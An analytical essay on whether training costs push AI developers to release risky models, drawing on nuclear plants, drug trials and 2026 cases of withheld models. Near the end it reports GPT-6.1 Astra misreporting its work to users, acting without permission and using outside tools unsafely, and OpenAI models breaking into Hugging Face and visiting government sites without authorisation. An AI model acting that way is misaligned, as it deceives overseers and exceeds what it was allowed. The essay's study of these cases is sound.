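Anthropic warns that any given training run may fail, and that runs can take months and cost "many millions of dollars", according to Financial Express. Among the reported risk factors, this comes closest to a warning about delayed or withheld models. Investors thus know that the company may have to write off a run that produced a bad model, but they have less explicit notice that it may have to shelve a very good one because it is dangerous. A plain warning about this would make withholding a model easier, since shareholders could hardly claim to be surprised.

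If a developer withheld a flagship model, its share price would probably fall, mostly because investors expected lower earnings. Managers might treat the fall as an additional reason to release, but they would be counting most of the loss twice, because V already measures those earnings. If the lost earnings are 10 and the company's value falls by 10, a manager who adds the two and sets V at 20 would accept a risk of 33% instead of 20%.

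A low share price hurts a company that needs to sell new shares soon, because the company must give up a larger stake to raise the same money. Anthropic has less need to sell shares now that it has raised $79 billion. Barmann's *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (2026) reports that OpenAI has put off its own listing, probably until 2027. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had signalled that the company would not go ahead while safety risks were mounting, according to the Los Angeles Times. A private company has no daily share price, but it still has to persuade investors at each fundraising round. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's heavy spending on compute had reduced demand for its shares.

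Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to release a model by voting. Its founders collectively control a single share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters, thezvi explains. The founders also have a lot of money in the company. Dario Amodei's 1.3% stake was worth $19.8 billion at the offering price, so a 10% fall after a withheld release would cost him about $2 billion on paper, while a disaster could cost him nearly the stake's full value.

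How much investors expect depends on the company's forecasts, which would be the same if the latest model had been just as good but cheap to train.

### What a three-month delay costs

A frontier model goes out of date quickly. In mid-September, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Epoch's index of model capabilities with 166 points, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on software engineering. Two months later, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* listed a test of GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2, the successors to the top two. Customers who can't get one company's new model therefore don't have to wait long for another company's.

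Suppose a model would earn 10, spread evenly over ten months, before rivals' newer models made it worthless. If delaying the release by three months doesn't change when those newer models arrive, the developer loses 3 in earnings, whether the training run cost 0.5 or 5.

Earnings are unlikely to be so even. If a model earns most when it is newest and its earnings fall steadily to zero by the tenth month, missing the first three months costs 5.1. If customers take time to adopt it, so that earnings rise steadily from zero after release, a three-month delay also costs 5.1, because adoption starts just as slowly and the company loses the highest-earning months at the end. The company would lose almost nothing by waiting only if the model's ten months began whenever it went on sale, which would require rivals to stop improving their models.

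These losses limit how long it is worth delaying a release to repair a model. In the earlier example, releasing a model with a 15% risk was worth 2.5, while waiting for a repair with an even chance of success was worth 4 if the repair took no time. Each month of delay now reduces the earnings by 1 and the value of waiting by about 0.5, so waiting three months is worth about 2.5, the same as releasing immediately. If the developer expected the repair to take six months and counted only its own gains and losses, it would do better to release the model despite the 15% chance of causing a disaster.

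Customers who leave during a delay might not come back, which would raise the cost further. Nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from two customers with no long-term contracts, according to the Los Angeles Times. But at the end of September, Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year, up from about 1,500 at the end of 2025.

Rivals also limit how much safety a developer gains by delaying a release. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, trail closed ones by six to seven months in cyber skills. If a developer withholds a model because it is good at hacking, an open model of similar skill may appear within the year. The delay still gives people time to fix weaknesses in their software, which may be very valuable. Withholding the model could also keep open models behind for longer than the estimate suggests,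 if their developers learn partly from the closed models that companies release.

A developer can reduce the pressure to release a model quickly by agreeing with its rivals to slow down together, because its model would then take longer to become outdated. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as a refusal to slow down alone. He writes that the company will bring in outside evaluators on its own but wants the rest of the industry to take part in anything further.

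### Cushions

A company that already sells good models can afford to hold one back. Customers were paying almost $10 billion a month for Claude and GPT models in August, and You and Bye think revenue would almost certainly keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because more people would start using them. But they are considering a halt across the whole industry. If one company withholds its model while others release theirs, its customers can switch to a competitor.

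Anthropic's third quarter is a rough test of what happens to a company that falls behind. thezvi thinks its models compared poorly with rivals' during those months and calls the resulting growth disappointing. Revenue nonetheless rose 47% in three months, to $16.96 billion, as The Business Times reports, but the company made an operating loss of $567 million, after a profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Anthropic was still releasing models, so a real gap in its releases might hurt more.

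Developers can also earn more from older models by moving chips from research to serving customers. This would slow research, and would help only if people wanted more of the existing models. But a company that needed cash for a few months could do this without releasing anything new.

The company's value also gives its owners a reason for caution. A disaster that costs 40, as in all these examples, would reduce Anthropic's $1.8 trillion value by only about 2%. In after-hours trading on their first day, the shares fell by about 5%, or $90 billion, over worries about competition and the wider market. A serious accident would probably cause a much larger fall. Managers can protect only the part of the company's value that depends on their own behaviour. Anthropic warns that an incident at any frontier developer could bring public anger and sweeping regulation on them all, according to Boston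 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Wang and Soni report that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety spending are unclear, though the company believes the market will reward trustworthy systems.

A laboratory inside a large company can also draw on its parent's other income. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory don't have to pay their bills from the next model, and if they withheld it, their parents could use the chips elsewhere. Google already divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and other AI products, which is partly why Epoch AI found it hard to estimate how much computing power DeepMind has. But a parent may want to build the model into many of its products, which makes release worth more to it than to a company that only sells access.

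The parent companies' spare cash is shrinking. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. They can borrow for a long time, but borrowing to build data centres makes them a little more like the laboratories that depend on their next model. The laboratories themselves have so far still been able to raise money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion to argue that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, although the largest developers' plans far exceed their profits.

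In the risk-shifting example, the assets behind a laboratory can determine whether its owners want to release a model. A dependent laboratory has other assets of 20, while another laboratory's parent has 50. Each laboratory has a debt of 8 and an identical finished model, and both spent the same on training. If tests indicate a 25% risk of disaster, the dependent laboratory's owners want to release the model and the parent's owners don't.

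If faulty hardware made both runs cost 4 more than planned, the dependent laboratory's owners would accept a risk of 39% instead of 32%, and the parent's owners would accept 15% instead of 14%. The effect is the same whether the companies borrow the extra 4 or pay it out of savings. The cost of a run can therefore make a rational owner more willing to release a dangerous model, but mainly at a company that the run has left poor. An overrun of $4 billion would have used up about 3% of the cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held in June.

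## What happened to other costly projects once built

Few people have had to shelve a finished AI model, but electricity companies and drug makers have decades of experience with expensive projects that turned out badly. Some had to decide whether to use a finished product. The costs of mergers and drug trials sometimes rose by accident, which provides a cleaner test of whether extra costs make companies reluctant to abandon a project.

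### Finished power plants that never ran

The Long Island Lighting Company, a New York State electricity company, originally expected its nuclear plant at Shoreham to cost $75 million. The cost grew to billions over more than two decades. The company finished the plant but never ran it commercially, and gave it up in 1989. Ross and Staw (1993), in *Organizational Escalation and Exit*, examined the company's decisions because almost all earlier research on escalation of commitment had dealt with individuals rather than organisations.

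Shoreham was one of several finished plants that never opened. The table lists three of them, along with a project that its owners abandoned before finishing.

| Plant | How far construction got | Who stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Shoreham, New York | finished | state and local officials, after a long dispute with the company |
| Zwentendorf, Austria | finished | voters, in a 1978 referendum |
| Bataan, the Philippines | finished but never fuelled | a new national government, in 1986 |
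| V.C. Summer, South Carolina | two reactors left unfinished | the owners, in 2017 |

The people who had built the three finished plants wanted to run them. The Long Island company kept trying to open its plant for years while state and county officials refused to take part in plans to evacuate the area after an accident. Austria's government supported Zwentendorf, but voters narrowly rejected it. The Philippine government decided against its own plant only after Corazon Aquino had replaced Ferdinand Marcos, whose government had ordered it. The new government had no earlier decision of its own to defend, and it had to repay the loans whether or not the plant ran.

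V.C. Summer's owners stopped construction without a referendum or a change of government, although they had already spent about $9 billion, roughly 18 times the cost of a half-billion-dollar training run. Their main contractor, Westinghouse, had gone bankrupt, and finishing the reactors would have cost more than they had spent so far. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia had the same contractor and were building the same kind of reactor, but they finished theirs. Both groups had spent billions, so the size of the sunk cost can't explain why they decided differently.

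A finished AI model is more like the finished plant at Shoreham than the half-built one at V.C. Summer, because its developer has little left to pay before it can start earning. Profit-seeking alone would lead owners to abandon half-built plants when the remaining bill is too large and to fight to open finished ones, which costs relatively little.

The Long Island company also had a financial reason to care about the money it had spent. American regulators generally let an electricity company charge customers for a plant only once it is in use, so the company risked never recovering its billions if Shoreham stayed shut. On the definition used here, much of the cost was not yet sunk, because the company could still have recovered it by opening the plant. In the 1989 settlement, the company gave up the plant, but the state let it raise its prices anyway. An AI developer lacks the company's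 incentive, since no regulator sets its prices according to what its training runs cost.

Famous failures are a poor guide to how often organisations cling to bad projects, because people mostly write about the projects that went wrong. Projects that managers cancel early rarely become famous, since they have had less time to lose large sums. Suppose that 100 large projects run into trouble halfway. Managers drop 60 and carry on with 40, of which 30 recover and 10 end in disaster. In a study of only the ten disasters, the managers carried on every time. Across all 100 projects, they carried on less than half the time, and they were right to do so in three cases out of four.

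Hundreds of finished nuclear reactors went into service, and only a handful never did. This doesn't show that owners ignored danger, since most of the reactors that opened were presumably worth opening. But it does mean that people have little experience of leaving a finished plant unused.

### Why organisations carry on

Ross and Staw describe how psychological, then social, then institutional forces keep a project going. At first, the people who chose the project want to believe that they chose well. Later, they have defended it in public and would lose face by backing out. Eventually departments, careers and long-term plans depend on it, and it could survive even if its original champions left.

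A training run lasts months, while Shoreham took decades, so an organisation has much less time to become dependent on a single model. But a company can reach the later stages of escalation before the run ends if it has promised investors a new flagship, hired people to sell it and planned other products around it. The number of people relying on the release would then matter more than the money already spent, so a cheap model with as many people depending on it would be just as hard to stop.

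In *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?*, Gwern Branwen accepts that sunk costs are probably a problem in large organisations, but he thinks the causes are mostly things like competition, not psychology. His main example is Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France developed together. The British government privately regarded it as a commercial disaster and nearly cancelled it, but political and legal obstacles kept both countries from pulling out. Branwen argues that at each point, groups of politicians and officials found it in their own interest to continue. The losses fell on the country as a whole and not on those groups, and people are more willing to carry on when somebody else is paying.

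He also doubts that anybody can do much about it. An organisation that constantly looked for sunk-cost thinking might become unable to decide anything, or might drop good projects because later managers had forgotten why they were started. One bank he mentions tried to stop its loan officers from standing by bad loans. The officers found ways around the new system, although the results seem to have improved overall.

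Branwen supports his claim about organisations mostly with examples, and he admits that some are only anecdotes. One example is Robert Campeau, who ruined his company by paying far too much for the Bloomingdale's department stores. Branwen asks whether Campeau would have been a good corporate raider without the same aggressiveness. That is a fair question, but it doesn't show whether the bidding was sensible.

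Branwen's account and Ross and Staw's are more similar than they seem. Once jobs and plans depend on a project, people may defend it out of ordinary self-interest, as Branwen would expect. The accounts differ more about the early period, when a few managers have little at stake except their pride. This difference affects how an AI developer could avoid releasing bad models. If self-interest is the cause, the developer would have to change what its managers gain and lose, and warning them about the sunk-cost effect would achieve little. If the cause is pride or a dislike of waste, changing who makes the decision might be enough.

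### Weak drugs and the companies that keep testing them

A drug goes through a small Phase I trial, mainly to check safety, then a larger Phase II trial that also tests whether it works, and finally a Phase III trial that can involve thousands of patients. After each phase, the drug company can drop the drug or pay for the next phase.

In December 2006, Pfizer stopped work on torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug in Phase III, after an independent safety board advised it to. More patients had died in the group taking the drug than in the comparison group. Pfizer had hoped torcetrapib would succeed Lipitor, its best-selling drug, and had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on it, about as much as a frontier training run costs.

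Pfizer's decision shows that a company can write off a sum of this size very quickly. However, the bad results also removed most of the reason to continue, because regulators would hardly have approved the drug. In the terms used for AI models, the gain from a release that goes well (V) had fallen to almost nothing, so even a company with no scruples would have stopped. But a developer whose model fails a safety test may still have a product that customers badly want. The safety board is a more useful precedent, because its members had seen the deaths and had no project to protect.

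Companies also drop drugs for less dramatic reasons. Epistemic AI (2026) used its own software to study 3,180 trials that companies terminated between 2013 and 2023, and announced that business decisions and portfolio changes were the most frequent triggers in Phases II and III. The announcement is partly advertising, and companies may cite "business reasons" when a drug isn't working. But a list of famous failures leaves out abandoned trials like these.

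Guedj and Scharfstein (2004), in *Organizational Scope and Investment*, studied which companies are slowest to drop a weak drug. They followed 235 cancer drugs that entered trials between 1990 and 2002. Large, established companies were testing 139 of them. Early-stage companies, which had annual revenues of $30 million or less and often only one drug in trials, were testing the other 96. They also divided the early-stage companies by whether they held at least $30 million in cash.

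| Company | Drugs | Reached Phase II within two years | Of those, reached Phase III within three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 139 | 45.3% | 34.9% |
| Early-stage, little cash | 55 | 50.9% | 25.0% |
| Early-stage, more cash | 41 | 75.6% | 3.2% |

The early-stage companies moved more of their drugs into Phase II than established companies did, but those drugs did worse there. On average, tumours shrank in 6% of patients in their trials, compared with 12% in trials by established companies. Only one of the 31 drugs that the cash-rich early-stage companies took into Phase II went on to Phase III.

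Guedj and Scharfstein explain this by what managers personally stand to lose. A company should start Phase II if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance that the trial succeeds, X is what success is worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company gets by dropping the drug. Managers who would lose their jobs or the value of their specialised knowledge add a private benefit, b, to the left-hand side. Take some invented numbers, with X = 100, I = 20 and A = 5. The company should go ahead if the chance of success is at least 25%, but a manager with b = 10 goes ahead at 15%. At an established company, senior managers choose among many drugs and have less reason to favour any one of them.

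Guedj and Scharfstein found no sign that early-stage companies were instead making bigger bets, accepting a lower chance of success for a larger reward. The two groups' drugs were about equally novel, and allowing for market size made no difference. Early-stage companies' drugs that reached the market earned an average of $12.7 million in their first year, compared with $99.7 million for established companies' drugs, although there were only seven in the early-stage group. An earlier study by Danzon and colleagues attributed such differences to small companies being worse at running trials. That could explain the early-stage companies' poor Phase II results, but not why those with more cash did worst.

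The same private benefit can affect a release decision. The developer in the running example should release only if the risk is below 20%, but a manager who also gets a private benefit of 2 from any release will accept a risk of up to 24%. She would accept this risk however little the training run had cost, because she fears losing her position. Guedj and Scharfstein's results are therefore relevant to how many other products a developer has, but provide little evidence about sunk costs.

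The early-stage companies with little cash had to persuade investors to pay for the next trial, and investors would refuse if the drug looked hopeless. This may explain why the findings about cash seem to conflict with the danger that owners will gamble when a company is nearly broke. A developer needs very little new money to release a finished model, so a shortage of cash wouldn't restrain it in the same way. Partners with money at stake don't seem to have restrained the drug companies. More than 60% of the early-stage companies' drugs were developed in an alliance, often with a large drug company, and these drugs were about as likely to advance as the others.

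### Basketball players and Singapore cars

A company may use an expensive asset more because it cost more, or because it is better. Research on American basketball shows how hard it is to separate these reasons.

Professional basketball teams choose young players in an annual draft, and players chosen earlier cost the team more. Staw and Hoang (1995) treated a player's place in the draft as the team's sunk cost, and found that teams gave players chosen earlier more time on court and kept them longer, even after allowing for how well they performed.

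However, statistics don't record everything a team knows about a player. If scouts saw a talent that would take years to develop, that talent would have influenced his place in the draft and given the coach a good reason to keep playing him. In *The econometrics and behavioral economics of escalation of commitment*, Camerer and Weber (1999) argue that researchers must account for rational explanations like this one before they can establish escalation. They re-examined Staw and Hoang's data and found that the effect persisted but was weaker and shorter-lived.

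Leeds, Leeds and Motomura (2015), in *Are Sunk Costs Irrelevant?*, measured playing time more carefully, allowing for games that players missed through injury or suspension, and looked for sudden jumps at the points in the draft where teams' commitments change. The last player chosen in the first round is probably about as good as the first chosen in the second, but teams commit much more money to first-round players. If sunk costs mattered, the first-round player should get noticeably more playing time. Leeds and colleagues found no such favouritism. *Basketball coaches are neoclassical*, a summary by IZA, the institute that published an earlier version of the paper, describes this as coaches behaving as standard economics predicts.

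All the studies could be right about what they measured. A test for jumps would miss a preference that rises smoothly with draft position, while Staw and Hoang's method would count hidden talent as escalation. Coaches decide who plays, but they may not have chosen the player or paid for him, so they may be less attached to him than the managers who did. The most careful of the three methods showed no effect, so basketball provides weak support at best for the idea that people overuse things that were expensive.

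Car buyers choose and pay for the thing they use. Singapore limits the number of cars by charging buyers a registration fee and making them bid for a ten-year certificate. Owners can get part of this money back if they take the car off the road, but they lose 25% of the fee and 20% of the certificate price as soon as they buy. *Sunk Cost Fallacy in Driving the World's Costliest Cars* (Ho, Png and Reza, 2017) used service records to measure how far people drove 8,264 cars of one brand, sold between 2000 and 2013. The sunk part averaged S$17,154 and changed as the government altered the number of certificates.

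Ho and colleagues estimated that a 10% higher sunk cost in a car goes with about 0.5% more driving. The sunk cost rose by S$13,038 between 2009 and 2013, which they estimated added 86 kilometres a month, or 5.6%, to driving during the first four years of ownership.

Ho and colleagues looked at how driving changed as each car aged, because a simple comparison of owners could mislead if only people who planned to drive a lot bought cars when prices were high. Following each car over time removes fixed differences between owners. They expected people who had paid more to drive more at first and then cut back faster as the pain of the payment wore off, and they found this pattern. Planning to drive a lot would not obviously explain why people who paid more cut back faster. They also tested and rejected other explanations, such as a temporary burst of enthusiasm that led people to buy at high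 prices. They found a similar effect in Hong Kong, where cars are also expensive.

In some other field experiments, families in Zambia who paid more for a water treatment did not use it more, and Kenyans' use of mosquito nets showed no clear relation to what they had paid. People may have had little to regret because these goods are much cheaper than a car in Singapore, or they may use essential goods whatever the price.

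Even if the Singapore result is right, the effect is small. Extrapolated far beyond the data, it implies that a tenfold rise in sunk cost would increase driving by about 12%. Training costs have risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4, but releasing a model is a yes-or-no decision, so an effect this small would change it only when the reasons for releasing and withholding were already closely balanced.

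### Costs that rose by accident

If some training runs had gone over budget by accident, researchers could more easily tell whether a model's training cost affects its release. Economists have found comparable accidents in company takeovers and drug trials.

In some takeovers, the buyer agrees to pay with a fixed number of its own shares, so the price can change before the deal closes. Suppose a company promises 10 million shares worth $10 each. If the stock market rises by 8.5% before closing and the company's shares rise equally, it pays $108.5 million instead of $100 million for the same business. *In Too Deep* (Guenzel 2025) compares American deals of this kind, going back to 1980, that were from the same year but experienced different market movements. A market movement 8.5 percentage points higher, the gap between the upper and lower quartiles of the sample, reduced the rate at which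 buyers later sold the acquired businesses by 8 to 9%.

This design avoids the problem in the basketball studies because the buyer has already judged the business and signed the contract before the price moves, so a higher price doesn't mean it expected more. Guenzel also checked whether market movements affected later sales in some other way. Market rises after a deal closed made no difference, and neither did rises during deals that fixed the price in dollars, where the buyer handed over fewer shares.

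The buyer gives up the same number of shares whatever the market does, so managers who keep the more expensive business seem to be reacting largely to its price. Branwen's explanation doesn't fit this result easily, since competition and political coalitions don't change with a few months of stock market movement. The effect fell by 30 to 50% once the chief executive who had made the deal left, and it was weaker at companies short of money. Guenzel concludes that psychology is an important cause, though chief executives may partly be responding to directors who think this way. He found no evidence that younger executives, who have more of a career to protect, were more affected.

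Drug trials are a closer comparison to AI, because the company has test results when it decides whether to continue. *Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) covers 11,228 projects that had completed Phase I or Phase II, excluding any that had missed their goals. It measures delays against the expected completion dates that American companies must state in advance. The average trial finished nearly a year late, which raises its cost because the company pays staff and looks after patients for longer.

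Companies were less likely to drop a drug after a long delay. Overall they dropped 31% of drugs at this point, and a delay one standard deviation longer lowered that rate by about 4 percentage points. A company might learn something during a delay, for instance by testing more doses, but Guenzel and Liu found no connection between delays and independent ratings of the drugs' quality, the amount of experimenting with doses, or expected sales.

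They also isolated delays that had nothing to do with the drug. Hospitals that run trials can handle only so many patients, so a trial slows down if other companies' trials crowd the same hospitals after it has started. These delays made companies about as reluctant to drop the drug as delays in general did. Guenzel and Liu reported in an earlier draft that companies were also more likely to continue when exchange-rate changes had made a trial unexpectedly expensive.

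A shortage of other projects can't explain the result, because the average company had 136 drugs in development. The link between delay and continuation was twice as strong when the same chief executive was in charge throughout the trial phase. This fits the idea that people defend their own decisions, for which the laboratory evidence is mixed. The link was also stronger for executives whose personal wealth depended more on the share price. Guenzel and Liu suggest that these executives worry about how investors will interpret the cancellation of a late project. In their model, a delay would have no effect if everyone knew the manager's ability, but a manager with something to hide may continue the project to avoid looking incompetent.

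A late and expensive training run could put an AI executive in the same position. Investors would already know about the delay, and withholding the model would give them a second reason to doubt her. The comparison is imperfect because the drugs had all passed their previous trial, and the companies were deciding whether to test them further, not whether to sell them. The estimated effect of delay is also modest, and companies dropped more than a quarter of these drugs even after longer delays.

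Companies that stuck with delayed drugs started fewer new projects. Guenzel and Liu also checked whether the extra commitment harmed patients. Among drugs that reached the market because of it, reports of harmful side effects were slightly more common, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The American drug regulator had reviewed those drugs before they went on sale, so the result can't show how many dangerous ones the companies would have sold without that review.

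## AI models that were withheld, delayed or restricted

AI developers have held back finished models several times since 2019. Most of these holds ended within a year, but a few models never came out. The table lists the best-known cases. Only two have a usable estimate of training cost, and for several the only evidence of the developer's reasons is its own account.

| Model | Year | Training cost | Reason for the hold | Who decided | Already available | Length of hold | What became of it |
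|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | 2019 | about $50,000 | fear of misuse | OpenAI | nothing | 9 months | released in stages |
| First Claude (Anthropic) | 2022–23 | unknown | safety research first | Anthropic | nothing | about a year | released |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2022–23 | $40 million | testing and tuning | OpenAI | older GPT models | 7 months | released |
| Behemoth (Meta) | 2025 | unknown | poor performance | Meta | smaller Llama 4 models | permanent | never released |
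| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2026 | unknown | skill at hacking | Anthropic | Claude Opus models | about 15 weeks | partners first, then a similar model for everyone |
| Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 | 2026 | unknown | government restrictions | US government | older models | unknown | later on sale |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | unknown | skill at hacking | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | strongest cyber features only | released with limits |
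| A Muse model (Meta) | 2026 | unknown | safety and security | Meta | earlier Muse models | unknown | unknown |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro (Google) | 2026 | unknown | unknown | Google | Gemini Flash models | permanent so far | overtaken by Gemini 4 |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | unknown | deception, exceeding its authority | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | permanent for this version | base model kept |
| Newest Claude models (Anthropic) | 2026 | unknown | weak detection of misuse | Anthropic | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 | ongoing in late November | undecided |

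### Early cases

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, in February 2019 but released only its smallest version, because it feared people would use the full model to write spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November. By then, two young researchers had built a copy with about $50,000 of cloud computing. OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so waiting cost it little.

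Anthropic trained its first Claude in spring 2022 and later said it had used the model for safety research instead of selling it. It began selling Claude in March 2023, when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. By then ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. Anthropic had nothing else on sale while it waited, but it could afford to wait because it had raised $580 million in April 2022. This may have been the most expensive hold in the table, though nobody can know how well the 2022 version of Claude would have sold.

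OpenAI finished GPT-4's main training in August 2022 and released the model seven months later. In between, OpenAI had outside experts attack the model to find its weaknesses and trained it to follow instructions better. Denain and Wu count that extra training as part of the final run, so by their measure GPT-4 was held back for less than seven months. Some of the public also used the model before its release. Microsoft confirmed on release day that its Bing chatbot, launched in February 2023, had been running on GPT-4.

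Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in 2021 but kept it from general use. It announced Bard, a product built on LaMDA, about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Google and Anthropic both ended long holds within four months of a rival's launch. Holding a model back becomes more expensive and less useful once a rival has released a product.

Meta's Behemoth shows that a company can write off a very large training run. In April 2025, Meta announced the model, which had about two trillion parameters, and released two smaller models from the same Llama 4 family, one of which it had trained with Behemoth's help. The Wall Street Journal reported in May that Meta had delayed Behemoth because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough, and The New York Times reported in July that the training was over and the results were poor. Meta never released it. Releasing Behemoth would have brought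 Meta little, so a company that ignored sunk costs would have dropped it too. But a company that couldn't bear to waste the run could have released it anyway, despite some embarrassment.

### Mythos and the limited release

Claude Mythos Preview is a harder case, because some customers wanted its most dangerous ability. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 but let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use it, saying it was too good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software to release publicly. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic first had models of this class in February and made them generally available in June, with stronger safeguards against hacking. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by waiting.

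Anthropic's staff began using Mythos on 24 February, according to *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on AI Futures Notes, a blog by the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale 15 weeks later, on 9 June, according to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed news post on Freedom Bunker. Ordinary testing would have taken some of that time anyway, so the delay that Anthropic added for safety was shorter. The AI Futures essay, written about four months after 24 February, still counted Mythos itself as withheld.

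Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter even though it was withholding Mythos from most customers, because its older Claude Opus models were selling well. In October, Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Even if Anthropic had never released a Mythos-class model, a comparable one would probably have been available within about eight months.

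Anthropic has kept both general and restricted access. On 9 November, it released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations. OpenAI made a similar compromise with GPT-6 Astra. At the start of September, it said Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cyber abilities in its own safety rules. Two days later, it began releasing the model but limited the strongest cyber features to a small group of testers.

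The running example helps explain why companies like this arrangement. At a 25% risk of disaster, the developer should withhold the model. But suppose that blocking the dangerous features cuts the risk to 5% and, because few customers need them, reduces the gain only from 10 to 9. The limited release is then worth 8.55 − 2 = 6.55. Even after an expensive training run, a developer can prefer a limited release to shelving the model without any sunk-cost effect.

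Limits on access only help if they work, though. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software developer's critical essay on Anthropic, points out that an unauthorised group got into Mythos on the day the company announced it.

### Other holds in 2026

According to AI Futures Notes, the US government also used export controls to delay Claude Fable, and it restricted GPT-5.6. The government had not paid for either training run, so these cases don't show whether a developer can resist its own sunk costs. They resemble the Philippine nuclear plant, where a new government decided against a project it had not started.

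Taiwan's United Daily News reported in October that Google had shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, and there seems to be no reliable public account of why. Google kept releasing its smaller Flash models and then, according to Freedom Bunker, released four Gemini 4 frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. With a new generation that close, Google may have had little to gain from releasing 3.5 Pro. Without a known reason, the case can't be counted as a decision about safety.

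Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September that the company had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. He was arguing that the industry didn't need to slow down together, and an example of a company restraining itself suited that argument. Meta was in a good position to wait because it had other Muse models available and a very profitable advertising business.

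In the latest known case, Anthropic postponed general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. Amodei (2026) listed this among the steps the company had already taken on its own in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause on all new advanced models, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* applies it only to some of them. The narrower description fits better with the release of Fable 5.2 three weeks earlier.

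Amodei called the delays costly, but investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that morning, according to Tech Trenches. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is hard to know how much of the rise was due to the essay.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October 2026, but on 28 September it said it would not. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) first reported the decision, in the Wall Street Journal, and called it a rare case of a major developer dropping a new release for safety reasons.

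The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. It was also less prone to what OpenAI calls "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard, NDTV Profit reports. But tests showed that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra, as it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and hadn't done. It also exceeded its authority more, carrying on without asking for permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

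These faults probably had something to do with the improvements. Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that OpenAI had designed the model to work more independently and to keep going when it met an obstacle. A missing permission is one kind of obstacle. Rai's *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

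Reporters disagreed about how final OpenAI's decision was. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, an Associated Press report, called it a delay, and Moon (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, called it a cancellation. Both descriptions are defensible, because OpenAI gave up this version and said it would work on making future models safer, but it can train the base model further into a different one. OpenAI had a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by mid-November and also launched a cheaper model under the GPT-6.1 name.

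OpenAI had other models to sell when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* that the company had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks earlier, and had since released two more models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Most people who would have paid for GPT-6.1 Astra could keep paying for GPT-6 Astra, which then led Epoch AI's index.

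Suppose customers would spend 10 on the new model, but would spend 8 on the old one if the new one were never released. A safe release then gains the developer only 2. If a disaster would cost 40, release pays only when the risk of disaster is below 2/42, or just under 5%. If the base model is also worth 1 to the developer when it withholds the finished version, the limit falls to 2.4%. A developer with nothing else to sell and no use for the base model would accept a risk of up to 20%, as before.

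The faults made the model less valuable as well as more dangerous. A company that lets an AI agent into its computer systems wants to know what the agent did there, so OpenAI might have lost customers by selling one that misreported its work. Pfizer's decision to stop work on torcetrapib was somewhat similar, because the bad results also destroyed most of the drug's commercial value. Mythos was different because buyers could want the model for its dangerous skill.

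OpenAI also had unusual reasons to be careful that week. In July, its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. OpenAI had just disclosed that its agents had visited government websites without authorisation, and it had stopped training its most advanced models. Its annual developer conference and a White House meeting of AI executives were both due the next day. Another accident would have been very embarrassing, so OpenAI had more to lose from a bad release. Nobody outside the company knows how much each of these reasons mattered.

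The episode confirms that a developer can withhold a finished frontier model, but OpenAI may have written off only a modest sum. OpenAI has not said whether GPT-6.1 Astra had its own base model or was trained further from GPT-6 Astra's. If they shared a base model, most of the money spent on training GPT-6.1 Astra had also paid for GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale.

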